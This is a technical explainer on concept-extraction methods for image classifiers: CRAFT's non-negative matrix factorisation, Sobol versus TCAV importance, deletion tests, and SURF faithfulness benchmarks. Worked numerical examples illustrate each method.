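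### Decomposing a new image

Once the concept bank W exists, the analyst can use it to describe any image, including a whole photograph. CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that minimise ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², where g(x) is the image's activation vector. This non-negative least squares problem is much easier than the full factorisation because W is already known.

The bank above fits an image with activations (4, 1, 4) exactly, with amounts of 4 and 1. For an image with activations (4, 0, 0), the closest fit is 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2), which leaves half of the squared activation unexplained. But the amount of the trouser concept is 2, the same as for the crop of trousers. An analyst who looks only at the amounts would conclude that this image contains the concept as much as the crop does, although the image activates only one of the concept's two units and may show something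 else.

The same problem could affect the explanation of the astronaut image that the network classified as a shovel. The concept bank comes from images classified as shovels, and few of them are likely to show a space suit. If no direction in the bank represents space suits, the decomposition has to represent the astronaut's trousers using other directions. "Ski pants" might then appear because it is the closest match in the bank, which wouldn't show that the network confuses the two garments. The size of the unexplained remainder would help an analyst judge whether this happened.

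### Two sets of concepts from the same data

Now suppose there are only two crops, one mostly of trousers with a little snow, (2, 1, 2), and one mostly of snow with a little of the trousers, (1, 2, 1). The concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) fit them exactly, with amounts of 2 and 1 for the first crop and 1 and 2 for the second. If the bank instead contains the rows themselves, (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), the fit is also exact, and each crop consists of one unit of its own concept.

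| Concept bank | Amounts in (2, 1, 2) | Amounts in (1, 2, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

One bank suggests that the network represents trousers and snow separately, and the other that it represents two kinds of scene, each containing both. Any pair (1, t, 1) and (s, 1, s) with s and t between 0 and ½ also fits exactly, so there are infinitely many banks between these two.

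A reader could not tell from the crops which bank the algorithm had found. With either bank, the first crop ranks highest for the first concept and the second crop for the second, so the reader would see the same pictures in the same order. Someone who expects networks to recognise objects would probably say "trousers" and "snow", while someone who expects them to recognise scenes could describe two scenes, and the pictures would support both readings equally.

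Matrix factorisations are generally not unique. As Fu and colleagues explain, if two matrices multiply to give the data, an analyst can transform one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. Requiring non-negative entries rules out many of these transformations, but not necessarily all. Reordering and rescaling the concepts are always possible and harmless.

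Whether a second solution matters depends on the purpose of the factorisation. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes between believing that the tables describe something real and simply wanting a summary that captures the part of interest. Someone who uses CRAFT to compress activations could accept either bank. But an engineer who says that a network mistook an astronaut's trousers for ski pants is making a claim about what the network represents, and needs some reason to prefer the bank behind that claim.

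### When the answer is unique

Laurberg and colleagues prove a necessary condition that is easy to check. For every pair of concepts, each must appear in at least one crop that contains none of the other. The two mixed crops fail this test because both contain some of each concept. Similarly, for every pair of directions, some unit must belong to one concept and not the other.

A stronger condition requires a pure example of every concept. It guarantees a unique answer, apart from order and scale, if the directions also have enough suitably placed zeros. Researchers who analyse satellite images call this the pure-pixel assumption, because each material on the ground must have a pixel that contains only that material (*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, 2025). The first example meets the condition, since it has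 a crop of trousers alone and a crop of snow alone. Adding these two crops to the second example would make its answer unique too. No mixture of (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) with non-negative amounts can produce (2, 0, 2), so the bank of scenes would no longer fit.

Pure examples are sufficient for a unique factorisation but not necessary. Laurberg and colleagues constructed one case in which every row mixed two of three components, and the components overlapped in the same proportion. The factorisation was unique when the weaker share was 10% or 30% of the stronger one, but not when it was 50% or 70%. Laurberg and colleagues also prove that if an exact factorisation is unique, sufficiently small errors in the data cause only small errors in the result. This matters because NMF only approximates real activations.

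Activations probably don't usually meet these conditions. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says it is unlikely in practice that both tables satisfy even one of the most relaxed conditions known to guarantee uniqueness. CRAFT's pooling step probably makes the conditions harder to meet, because a unit's average is zero only if the unit is inactive at every position in the crop. Some concepts may also never occur alone, such as a parachute's canopy and the sky around it.

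Researchers often add a further requirement, such as a preference for tables with many zeros, to select one of the possible answers. Fel and colleagues did not, for simplicity, but they call it a promising direction. In the second example, the analyst would still have to choose which table should have the zeros. The bank of trousers and snow has three zeros in W and none in U, while the bank of scenes has none in W and two in U. Preferring zeros in the directions (W) therefore favours objects, and preferring them in the amounts (U) favours scenes. To choose, the analyst would need a reason to believe that the network organises its activations in one of these ways.

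### Do repeated runs agree?

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique and that they have no formal guarantee. Computing the best factorisation is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. CRAFT therefore alternates between the two tables, holding one fixed while it improves the other. Each step is manageable, but the process may stop at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones. Different starting points could then lead to different concepts, with different errors.

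Fel and colleagues report low variance between runs and find this somewhat reassuring. The experiments they cite measure how the network's score for a class changes as they remove concepts or add them back. If the changes are similar across runs, the extracted sets of concepts have a similar overall influence on the score, but they could still contain different concepts.

The starting point is another reason for caution. CRAFT begins from a solution computed by the software library scikit-learn, which starts from an approximate singular value decomposition of the data, so runs on the same activations probably begin in nearly the same place. In the example with two mixed crops, a solver that always began at the same point would return the same bank every time, even though infinitely many others fit equally well. Random, widely separated starting points would give a better test.

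The 2023 comparison of NMF with k-means and PCA offers more direct evidence, since Fel and colleagues matched the concept vectors themselves across subsets of 1,000 images. NMF's instability score was 0.14 on a ResNet50, 0.16 on MobileNetV2 and 0.17 on EfficientNetV2. If the score is one minus the cosine similarity, as seems likely, the matched vectors had an average similarity of about 0.83 to 0.86. That is reasonably stable, though the average could still be this high if a few concepts changed completely.

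Even a stable method can recover the wrong concepts. Semi-NMF, one of the two modified versions, was among the stable methods in *Archetypal SAE*. But when Fel and colleagues used their collages to test whether each object got its own concept, Semi-NMF reached only 83% accuracy on DINOv2. Each collage contained four objects from a set of 9 to 20. If all the objects were equally common, a detector that always answered "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. The test didn't include CRAFT's ordinary NMF, so it doesn't show whether CRAFT's own concepts are correct.

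### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts look like a jumble because the chosen layer has already merged several things. Fel and colleagues explain that activations for images of the same class tend to become more alike toward a classifier's final layer, which has to separate the classes. Different concepts within the class can then blend together.

For example, suppose crops of a parachute's canopy and crops of its harness both produce the activations (3, 1) at a late layer. No factorisation of that layer can separate them, because their rows are identical. If the canopy crops produce (2, 0, 1) and the harness crops produce (0, 2, 1) at an earlier layer, factorising that layer could separate them.

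CRAFT uses this fact to split a concept into sub-concepts. The analyst takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the concept, runs them through the network up to an earlier layer, and factorises the new activations. The analyst can repeat the process on any sub-concept that remains unclear, which gives a hierarchy. Fel and colleagues see the initial extraction as the same kind of step, because it takes images that share a class at the output and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

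The 10% rule limits what the sub-concepts describe. If a concept is present in 40% of the crops, the split excludes three quarters of those crops. Any sub-concept that appears mainly in weaker examples will be missing from the hierarchy, and readers would not be able to tell.

CRAFT's recursion into earlier layers is also in tension with the team's later conclusion that analysts should use the penultimate layer. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from four successive blocks of a ResNet50, and the last block generally scored best on their measures of extraction quality. Their estimates of a concept's importance also became more faithful towards the end of the network. Some of the late layer's advantage may come from the merging itself, because activations that have become alike are easier to summarise with a few directions. Sub-concepts may therefore be easier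 to understand, as tests with volunteers suggested, but less stable or harder to connect to the network's decision.

### Finding a concept in an image

The amounts u describe how much of each concept an image contains, but not where the concept appears. To produce a concept attribution map, CRAFT applies an ordinary attribution method to the amount of one concept instead of the score for a class. Many of these methods need a gradient, which measures how much the amount would change if each pixel changed slightly.

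Standard software can calculate how the activations depend on the pixels. Calculating how the amounts depend on the activations is harder, because the amounts come from a minimisation rather than a formula. One shortcut is to treat g(x) = uWᵀ as ordinary linear equations and solve them with the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that doesn't have one. But Fel and colleagues point out that this method doesn't prevent negative amounts, which aren't allowed.

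The problem arises if we use the bank of scenes from the earlier example, (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), on a new image with the activations (1, 0, 1).

| | Pseudo-inverse | Non-negative least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of the two concepts | 0.67 and −0.33 | 0.44 and 0 |
| Gradient of the first amount, by unit | (0.33, −0.33, 0.33) | (0.22, 0.11, 0.22) |

The pseudo-inverse gives a negative amount of the second concept, which has no meaning in this model. It also gets the sign of the second unit wrong, so pixels that activate this unit count against the first concept when they should count slightly in its favour. A heatmap based on these numbers would mislead the reader about which parts of the image contain the concept.

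CRAFT uses implicit differentiation instead. At the solution, every concept satisfies one of two conditions. If its amount is positive, a tiny change to the amount would not reduce the error. If its amount is zero, the error could fall only if the amount became negative, or not at all. These conditions form a system of equations, F(u, a) = 0, where a stands for the activations and u also includes some auxiliary variables for the constraints. When a changes slightly, u must change so that the equations still hold, which gives

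∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a.

In the example, the second amount stays at zero under small changes, so only the first can change. The first amount equals (2a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃)/9, which gives the gradient in the right-hand column. The software multiplies this gradient by the gradient of the activations with respect to the pixels, and it doesn't have to retrace the solver's steps. Scikit-learn does not supply the auxiliary variables, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

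Attribution methods that don't use gradients also work. They make many versions of the image with parts covered or altered, and the software solves a new least squares problem for each version.

For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues used gradients to map six concepts that "seem to be" the engine, the saw blade, the human head, the vegetation, the jeans and the tree trunk. Such maps can correct some mistaken readings. If an analyst calls a concept "jeans" and its map marks the ground, the name is probably wrong. But a map over the trousers, like any heatmap, can't show whether the concept is "jeans", "blue fabric" or "legs". Maps also depend on the concept bank, so a second bank that fits the activations just as well can produce different maps for the same photograph.

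### Where the analyst's expectations come in

The analyst chooses the layer, the crop size, the number of concepts and which concepts to split. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can keep adjusting them until the crops match a favourite explanation, perhaps without noticing.

Recursion makes the choice of layer less important, since a poor first choice is no longer final, but the analyst still decides where to start and which earlier layer to use next. If one layer gives "ski pants" and another gives "dark folds", the analyst will probably prefer the first because the concept is more familiar. That is a poor reason to choose a layer, since the network may use patterns that have no everyday name.

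Crop size affects which names seem plausible for a concept. A small crop from a picture of someone shovelling snow might contain only creased fabric, while a larger one includes the legs, the boots and the ground. An analyst who suspects that texture matters can choose small crops and find textures. Small crops are also more likely to contain only one thing, which helps make the factorisation unique, but they remove surroundings that the network may depend on. Fel and colleagues give no rule for choosing the crop size.

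The number of concepts can determine whether two things appear together or separately. With only one concept, the best fit gives the crop of trousers against snow a score of roughly 1.6, and the crops of trousers alone and snow alone roughly 1 each. A reader who sees the mixed crop ranked highest could take trousers against snow for a single concept. With two concepts, the trousers and the snow separate. With three, each crop can become its own concept, because any table equals itself multiplied by the identity matrix. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) also uses this trivial solution to show that a factorisation need not be unique. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts for every class, which at least prevents them from adjusting the number to suit each result, but 25 may be too many for a class with little variety and too few for one with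 a lot. They warn that a class needs enough images to yield a relevant concept bank, so results may be poor where data are scarce.

An analyst can fix the starting layer, the crop size and the number of concepts before looking at any crops. The decision to split a concept is harder to fix in advance, because Fel and colleagues recommend splitting when people don't understand the concept, and they note that no mathematical measure of understandability exists. The decision therefore depends on the analyst's own reaction. The analyst re-examines a confusing concept at an earlier layer, but accepts the label "ski pants" for one that fits it at first sight, even if that concept also merges several things. Splitting some of the concepts that already seem clear would show how often a convincing label has been given to a mixture.

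## Checking that the network uses a concept

CRAFT finds concepts that reconstruct a layer's activations well, whether or not they affect the network's output. A concept can therefore account for much of the layer's activity and be recognisable in its image crops, yet have no effect on the output.

In the bank from the earlier example, trousers are (1, 0, 1) and snow is (0, 1, 0). Suppose the later layers compute the score for "shovel" by adding the first and third activations. The crop of trousers against snow, (2, 3, 2), scores 4. Removing the snow gives (2, 0, 2), which still scores 4. The factorisation nevertheless needs a snow concept to explain the second activation, and a reader would probably accept it because people associate shovels with snow.

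Researchers test whether a concept matters by changing how much of it is present and watching the output. TCAV uses an infinitely small change, while CRAFT uses changes large enough to remove the concept.

### TCAV's importance score

For an image x and a concept vector v of length 1, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class to the concept as

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(g(x) + εv) − h(g(x))] / ε,

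where h gives the score for the class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the concept's direction. To calculate it, the software multiplies the gradient of h by v, entry by entry, and adds the results. In the shovel example the gradient is (1, 0, 1), so the sensitivity is 0 for snow and about 1.4 for trousers.

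The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. A statistical test then compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes.

The TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that the derivatives have no known scale, which is why TCAV uses only their signs. A concept that raises the class score slightly in every image therefore gets 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of images and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.6. If only a linear step separates the layer from the output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1.

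A derivative also doesn't measure what the concept has already contributed. Suppose a class score rises with the amount of a concept until the amount reaches 1, then stays flat. In an image with an amount of 5, the concept accounts for the whole rise, but the derivative is zero because adding a little more wouldn't change the score. *Best of both worlds* raises this problem, called saturation, and adds that even a high derivative shows only that the gradient lines up with the concept vector.

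In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that the gradients of large vision networks are noisy, and get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. For example, suppose the output is u + 0.1 sin(100u), where u is the amount of a concept. Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.95, so the concept clearly matters. But the slope varies between −9 and 11, and is positive for only about 53% of the values of u in that range. If the images were spread evenly over the range, the TCAV score would be about 0.53, close to the 0.5 that random signs would give.

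*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations along the concept vector and measures the new output instead of taking a derivative. This accounts for nonlinearity in the later layers, which TCAV treats as linear.

The concept vector can also make scores unreliable. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors taken from linear classifiers, as in TCAV, may produce arbitrary TCAV scores. In one experiment with artificial birds, the researchers knew what the network should be sensitive to. For the concept "wing", noise in the vector outweighed the real effect and made the overall sensitivity negative when it should have been positive. This objection doesn't obviously apply to CRAFT, which gets its vectors by reconstructing the activations rather than by training a classifier.

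### Random masks and the total Sobol index

CRAFT's importance score comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. For each concept, CRAFT multiplies the amount in the image by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. It then rebuilds the activations from the reduced amounts, passes them through the later layers and records the output Y.

For an image of trousers against snow, the concept amounts are 2 for trousers and 3 for snow. Masks of 0.5 and 0.2 reduce them to 1 and 0.6, which gives the activations (1, 0.6, 1) and a shovel score of 2. Over many random masks, the score changes with the trouser mask but not with the snow mask.

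The total Sobol index turns this into a number:

Sᵢᵀ = E[V(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / V(Y).

Here V is the variance, E is the average, and M₋ᵢ is the set of all masks except the one for concept i. The calculation holds the other masks fixed, varies the mask for concept i, and takes the variance of the output. It then averages this variance over all settings of the other masks and divides the average by the output's total variance.

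Suppose Y = 3M₁ + M₂, where the masks M₁ and M₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of Y is 9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12. Varying only M₁ gives a variance of 9/12, whatever M₂ is, so the first concept's index is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

Now suppose Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept matters only if the other is present. The average of M² is 1/3 and the average of M is 1/2, so the total variance is (1/3)² − (1/2)⁴ = 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With M₂ fixed, varying M₁ gives a variance of M₂²/12, which averages 1/36, or 4/144. The first concept's index is therefore 4/7, and by symmetry so is the second's.

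These indices add up to 8/7 because they count the interaction twice. Fel and colleagues derive the index from a decomposition that divides the variance into a share for each concept alone, each pair, each group of three and so on. These shares add up to 1, and a concept's total index is the sum of every share that involves it.

| Output | First concept alone | Second concept alone | Interaction | Total indices |
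|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M₁ + M₂ | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 9/10 and 1/10 |
| M₁M₂ | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 and 4/7 |

With 25 concepts, there would be more than 33 million shares to calculate. CRAFT instead estimates the total indices directly from a sample of masks spread more evenly than purely random draws would be.

Masks help with noisy gradients because they change the amounts substantially. In the example with the rapidly swinging slope, masking an amount of 1 produces a variance of about 0.083 from the steady rise and only about 0.005 from the ripple.

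However, the index has no sign. An output of 3M₁ − M₂ gives the same 0.9 and 0.1 as 3M₁ + M₂, although the second concept counts against the class. A reader who assumes that every influential concept supports the label "shovel" could mistake evidence against the label for evidence for it. The index is also relative. An output of 0.003M₁ + 0.001M₂ gives 0.9 and 0.1 as well, so a concept can score highly even if no concept affects the output much.

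### Deletion and insertion tests

Fel and colleagues compared the two importance scores using deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes concepts from the rebuilt activations, starting with the highest ranked, and records how quickly the class score falls. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order.

If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to a score of 4, deleting the larger contribution first lowers the score to 1 and then 0, while deleting the smaller first lowers it to 3 and then 0. Inserting the larger first raises the score from 0 to 3 and then 4, while inserting the smaller first raises it to 1 and then 4. A good ranking, which puts larger contributions first, therefore makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly.

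The tests used a version of ResNet50 and 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, with five random seeds. Ranking concepts by their Sobol indices gave steeper curves than ranking them by TCAV scores. The same was true when Fel and colleagues replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorisation methods. They report the results only as curves, without a summary number, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

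The comparison favours the Sobol index because the test and the index rely on almost the same operation. Both reduce the amounts, rebuild the activations with the same concept bank and measure the same class score, so it would have been surprising if TCAV had done better. The result still shows that small steps predict the effect of removing a concept less well than large ones do, and that effect is probably what an engineer wants to know.

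Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. For "chain saw", the concepts mainly reflected the colours in the crops and differed drastically from those of the trained network. This suggests that CRAFT's usual concepts depend on what the network has learned. The test doesn't show that the network uses those concepts in its decisions.

### What the tests leave out

Masking changes only the part of the activations that the concepts can rebuild. In the earlier example of an image with activations (4, 0, 0), the closest fit was (2, 0, 2), which contained an amount 2 of the trouser concept. If the class score equals the first activation, the original image scores 4 and the rebuilt version scores 2. Masking gives Y = 2M₁, so the trouser concept has a total index of 1, the highest possible, even though half the original score comes from something no concept in the bank describes.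 Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the original and rebuilt predictions would reveal this drop in score.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two further objections to deletion. The first is that it isn't clear how to delete a concept. Setting its amount to zero isn't guaranteed to remove it completely and leave every other concept unchanged.

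The two concept banks from the previous section illustrate the problem. An image with activations (3, 3, 3) contains three units each of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) in the first bank, or one unit each of (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) in the second. The score is again a₁ + a₃, which is 6 here. Deleting the first concept reduces the score to 0 with the first bank but to 2 with the second, because (1, 2, 1) still activates the trouser units. If a reader calls the first concept "trousers" in both banks, the same network will seem to depend on trousers completely with the first bank and partly with the second.

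The other objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike those of any real image. For example, masks can remove the sky around a parachute and leave the canopy. With 25 independent masks, the chance that every concept keeps at least half its strength is about 1 in 34 million, so almost every masked vector weakens some concepts heavily while leaving others nearly intact. The network was not trained on such combinations, so its output may not reflect how it processes photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

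A deletion test changes what the later layers receive, so it provides some evidence about cause and effect. Rejecting such tests entirely as unreliable therefore seems too strong. A test's result would be more convincing if smaller changes, which stay closer to real activations, gave the same ranking.

### The hidden surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to ask whether the explanation is enough to work out the network's output. This requires a surrogate, a rule that computes class scores from the explanation. The explanation is faithful if the surrogate's scores match the network's.

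They argue that earlier measures made this too easy because their surrogates do much of the computation themselves. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rebuild the activations from the concepts and pass them through the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy, trains an additional small network to rebuild the activations. Readers see only some concepts, the amount of each, and importance scores, and have to connect these to the answer in their heads. If the connection requires a calculation with thousands of hidden weights, a high faithfulness score doesn't mean the reader has learned how the network reached its answer.

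Both surrogates also ignore the importance scores, so an explanation could assign completely wrong importances to its concepts without scoring any worse. Both measures use only the correct or predicted class, so they don't detect errors in the other classes' scores.

The alternative from Kumar and Ahuja, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), predicts the score for class c by a weighted sum:

ŷ_c = Σₖ α_{c,k} p_{c,k},

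where p_{c,k} is the amount of the class's k-th concept and α_{c,k} is its importance. SURF then measures the error in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores over all classes. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this probability error is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. It ranges from 0 to 1.

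To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that was correct by construction. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations by a weight vector for each class, so they used each weight vector's direction as a concept and its length as the importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts too. With a sound measure, the error should rise at each step. The network was a ResNet50 retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects. The table shows the probability error.

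| Measure | Network's own weights | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Zhang and colleagues' surrogate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF behaved as expected, but the test suits it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes. The test was also hard for ConceptSHAP's surrogate, a small network that had to rebuild all the activations from a single number because each class had one concept. The result for Zhang and colleagues' surrogate is fair. It confirms that their measure can't detect wrong importances, though it can still detect useless concepts.

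An explanation with a perfect SURF score would be of little use to readers. Its concept for "shovel" is the direction that the network uses to recognise shovels, so they would learn nothing from it about blades, handles or snow. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF measures only faithfulness and recommend pairing it with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

### How existing methods score

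Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods on the same ResNet50, with five concepts per class. The last column shows how often the surrogate and the network ranked the same class first.

| Method | Probability error | Average score error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
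| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's surrogate picked the same top class as the network 90.6% of the time, but CRAFT's probability error was almost the same as that of a completely random explanation (0.883).

Two features of CRAFT help to explain this odd combination. One is that a Sobol index isn't a weight. In the example Y = 3M₁ + M₂, an image containing one unit of each concept has a full score of 4, but SURF multiplies these amounts by the indices 0.9 and 0.1 and predicts a score of 1. The indices rank the concepts correctly but don't have the right scale. Doubling every concept's vector and halving all the amounts gives an equivalent explanation with the same Sobol indices, but it halves SURF's prediction. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the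 importances from the network's last-layer weights, which do have the right scale.

The other feature is that CRAFT's amounts and Sobol indices are never negative. Apart from any constant for the class, its surrogate can't predict a score below zero, even when the network detects strong evidence against the class. This may also be why CRAFT did so badly on a different network that predicts which attributes are present in photographs of faces. A surrogate that can only add evidence would tend to predict that every attribute is present. CRAFT's surrogate was right 19.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

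Kumar and Ahuja emphasise a different cause. CRAFT builds each concept bank from images of a single class, but SURF evaluates every bank on every image, so the shovel concepts must produce a suitably low shovel score for a photograph of a dog. CRAFT wasn't designed for this, although explaining why the network chose "shovel" over "chain saw" would require something similar.

The benchmark gives good reason to doubt that the network's scores can be calculated from CRAFT's amounts and importances. CRAFT's concepts may still contribute to those scores, though, and SURF doesn't measure whether removing a concept would change the network's answer.

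Using more concepts didn't solve the problem. As the number of concepts grew, Zhang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts, which qualifies the advantage Grobrügge and colleagues found with a deletion test.

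The rankings also changed somewhat between networks. On Inception-V3, CRAFT's probability error fell to 0.652, but its surrogate matched the network's top class only 8.4% of the time. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on all three object classifiers, but the rate at which it matched the top class dropped to 62.4% on one and 72.0% on another.

SURF works only at a network's last layer, where the step from activations to scores is linear, so it can't assess the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds at earlier layers. For those, an analyst still has to use masking or deletion, despite the problem of unrealistic activations.

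### Differences between concepts

A single score for a whole method can also hide differences between its concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts one at a time on 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four datasets. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One system outlined these structures, and another, a vision-language model, answered a fixed written prompt about them.

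The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different regions blacked out. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly blacking out regions affected the evidence for a concept and how much the system's response for that concept changed. The table shows the range of average correlations across the four datasets, under one of the study's two ways of weighting the altered images.

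| Concept | Outlining system | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

For the vision-language model, the correlation was statistically significant for blood vessels in all four datasets, but not for the other two concepts in any of them. For the outlining system, it was significant in only three of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset. Checking the vision-language model on blood vessels would therefore give a doctor little evidence for trusting its output on lesions.

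The test itself may cause some of the difference. Blood vessels run across the whole retina, so blacking out more regions removes more of them. The optic disc, however, lies in one or two regions, so it is either mostly visible or mostly hidden. The study is also small, and blacked-out regions are as unrealistic as masked activations.

CRAFT's Sobol index measures how much a concept affects a network's output, whereas ConceptSMILE checks whether a system's statement about a concept depends on the relevant part of the image. The ConceptSMILE experiment doesn't include a diagnosis, so it can't show whether the concept influences one. A system could respond correctly to every lesion and still base its diagnosis on something else. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't prove that a concept causes a model's output.

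### Why the name is still untested

Kumar and Ahuja's randomisation test suggests a way to see which errors these checks can catch. If someone swapped the names of CRAFT's two concepts for the astronaut, "dirt" and "ski pants", the Sobol indices, the deletion and insertion curves and the SURF errors would all stay the same, because none of the calculations uses the names. A test of the names would have to give a worse result after the swap.

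The checks can detect a direction that the network barely uses, or a ranking that puts such a direction first. This gives some protection against confirmation bias if the analyst ranks the concepts before looking at their image crops. An analyst who expects a shovel detector to rely on snow then can't rank the snow concept higher just because its crops look convincing.

ConceptSMILE depends on names, because the researchers chose "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" in advance and the systems had to respond to those things. With CRAFT, a high Sobol index may make a wrong name more persuasive. "Ski pants, the most influential concept" sounds like a finding about ski pants, but the index measures only the influence of the direction that was given that name.

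## Making pictures of a concept

People usually name a concept from pictures alone, so misleading pictures can lead to a wrong name even when the network really uses the concept. The pictures can be exemplars, which are crops of real images, or feature visualisations, which are synthetic. The CRAFT paper recommends showing both side by side and claims that this reduces confirmation bias.

### Real crops and synthetic images

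Exemplars come from photographs, so they resemble the images the network processes in use. But each one contains many things, such as trousers and snow, and the reader can't see which of them raised the activation. A synthetic image can isolate the cause, because the algorithm is unlikely to add snow if snow doesn't activate the concept. However, synthetic images often look strange, with repeated fragments and unnatural colours, so the reader has to guess what they depict.

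*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that exemplars are significantly easier to interpret when the most strongly activating patch and class are added to the usual display of whole images. But a class name also suggests an interpretation before the reader has looked closely, and a display can seem clearer without making the reader's interpretation more accurate.

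Both kinds of picture usually show a concept only at its highest activation levels. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an image generator to picture one concept from the vision network DINOv3 at several levels of activation. At the highest levels, the images consistently contained a tennis ball. At lower levels, they showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably label the concept "tennis ball" and miss the court imagery.

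Zhou and colleagues suggest sampling images from the whole range of activations, with more weight on stronger ones. If p(x) is how common an image x is and s(x) is its activation, they sample images in proportion to p(x) exp(βs(x)), where β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 5 and 1% have 10. With β = 1, about 94% of the sampled images would have an activation of 10.

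| Activation | All images | Only images above 4 | Reweighted with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 90% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 42.6% |

The cut-off selects mostly images that barely pass it, while a display of the top few would contain only images with an activation of 10. Reweighting keeps images at every activation level. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, the reweighted one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

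### Activation maximisation

Most feature visualisation relies on activation maximisation, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) traces to 2009. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary image, calculates how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this, often hundreds of times.

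Without further constraints, adjusting an image to raise a concept's activation produces noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number is a brightness from 0 to 1 and affects the activation with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern. Changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A person would barely notice this change, but it would have a strong effect on the network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization*, Fel and colleagues link these noisy patterns to the same weakness that lets tiny changes to a photograph fool a classifier. The patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist such changes.

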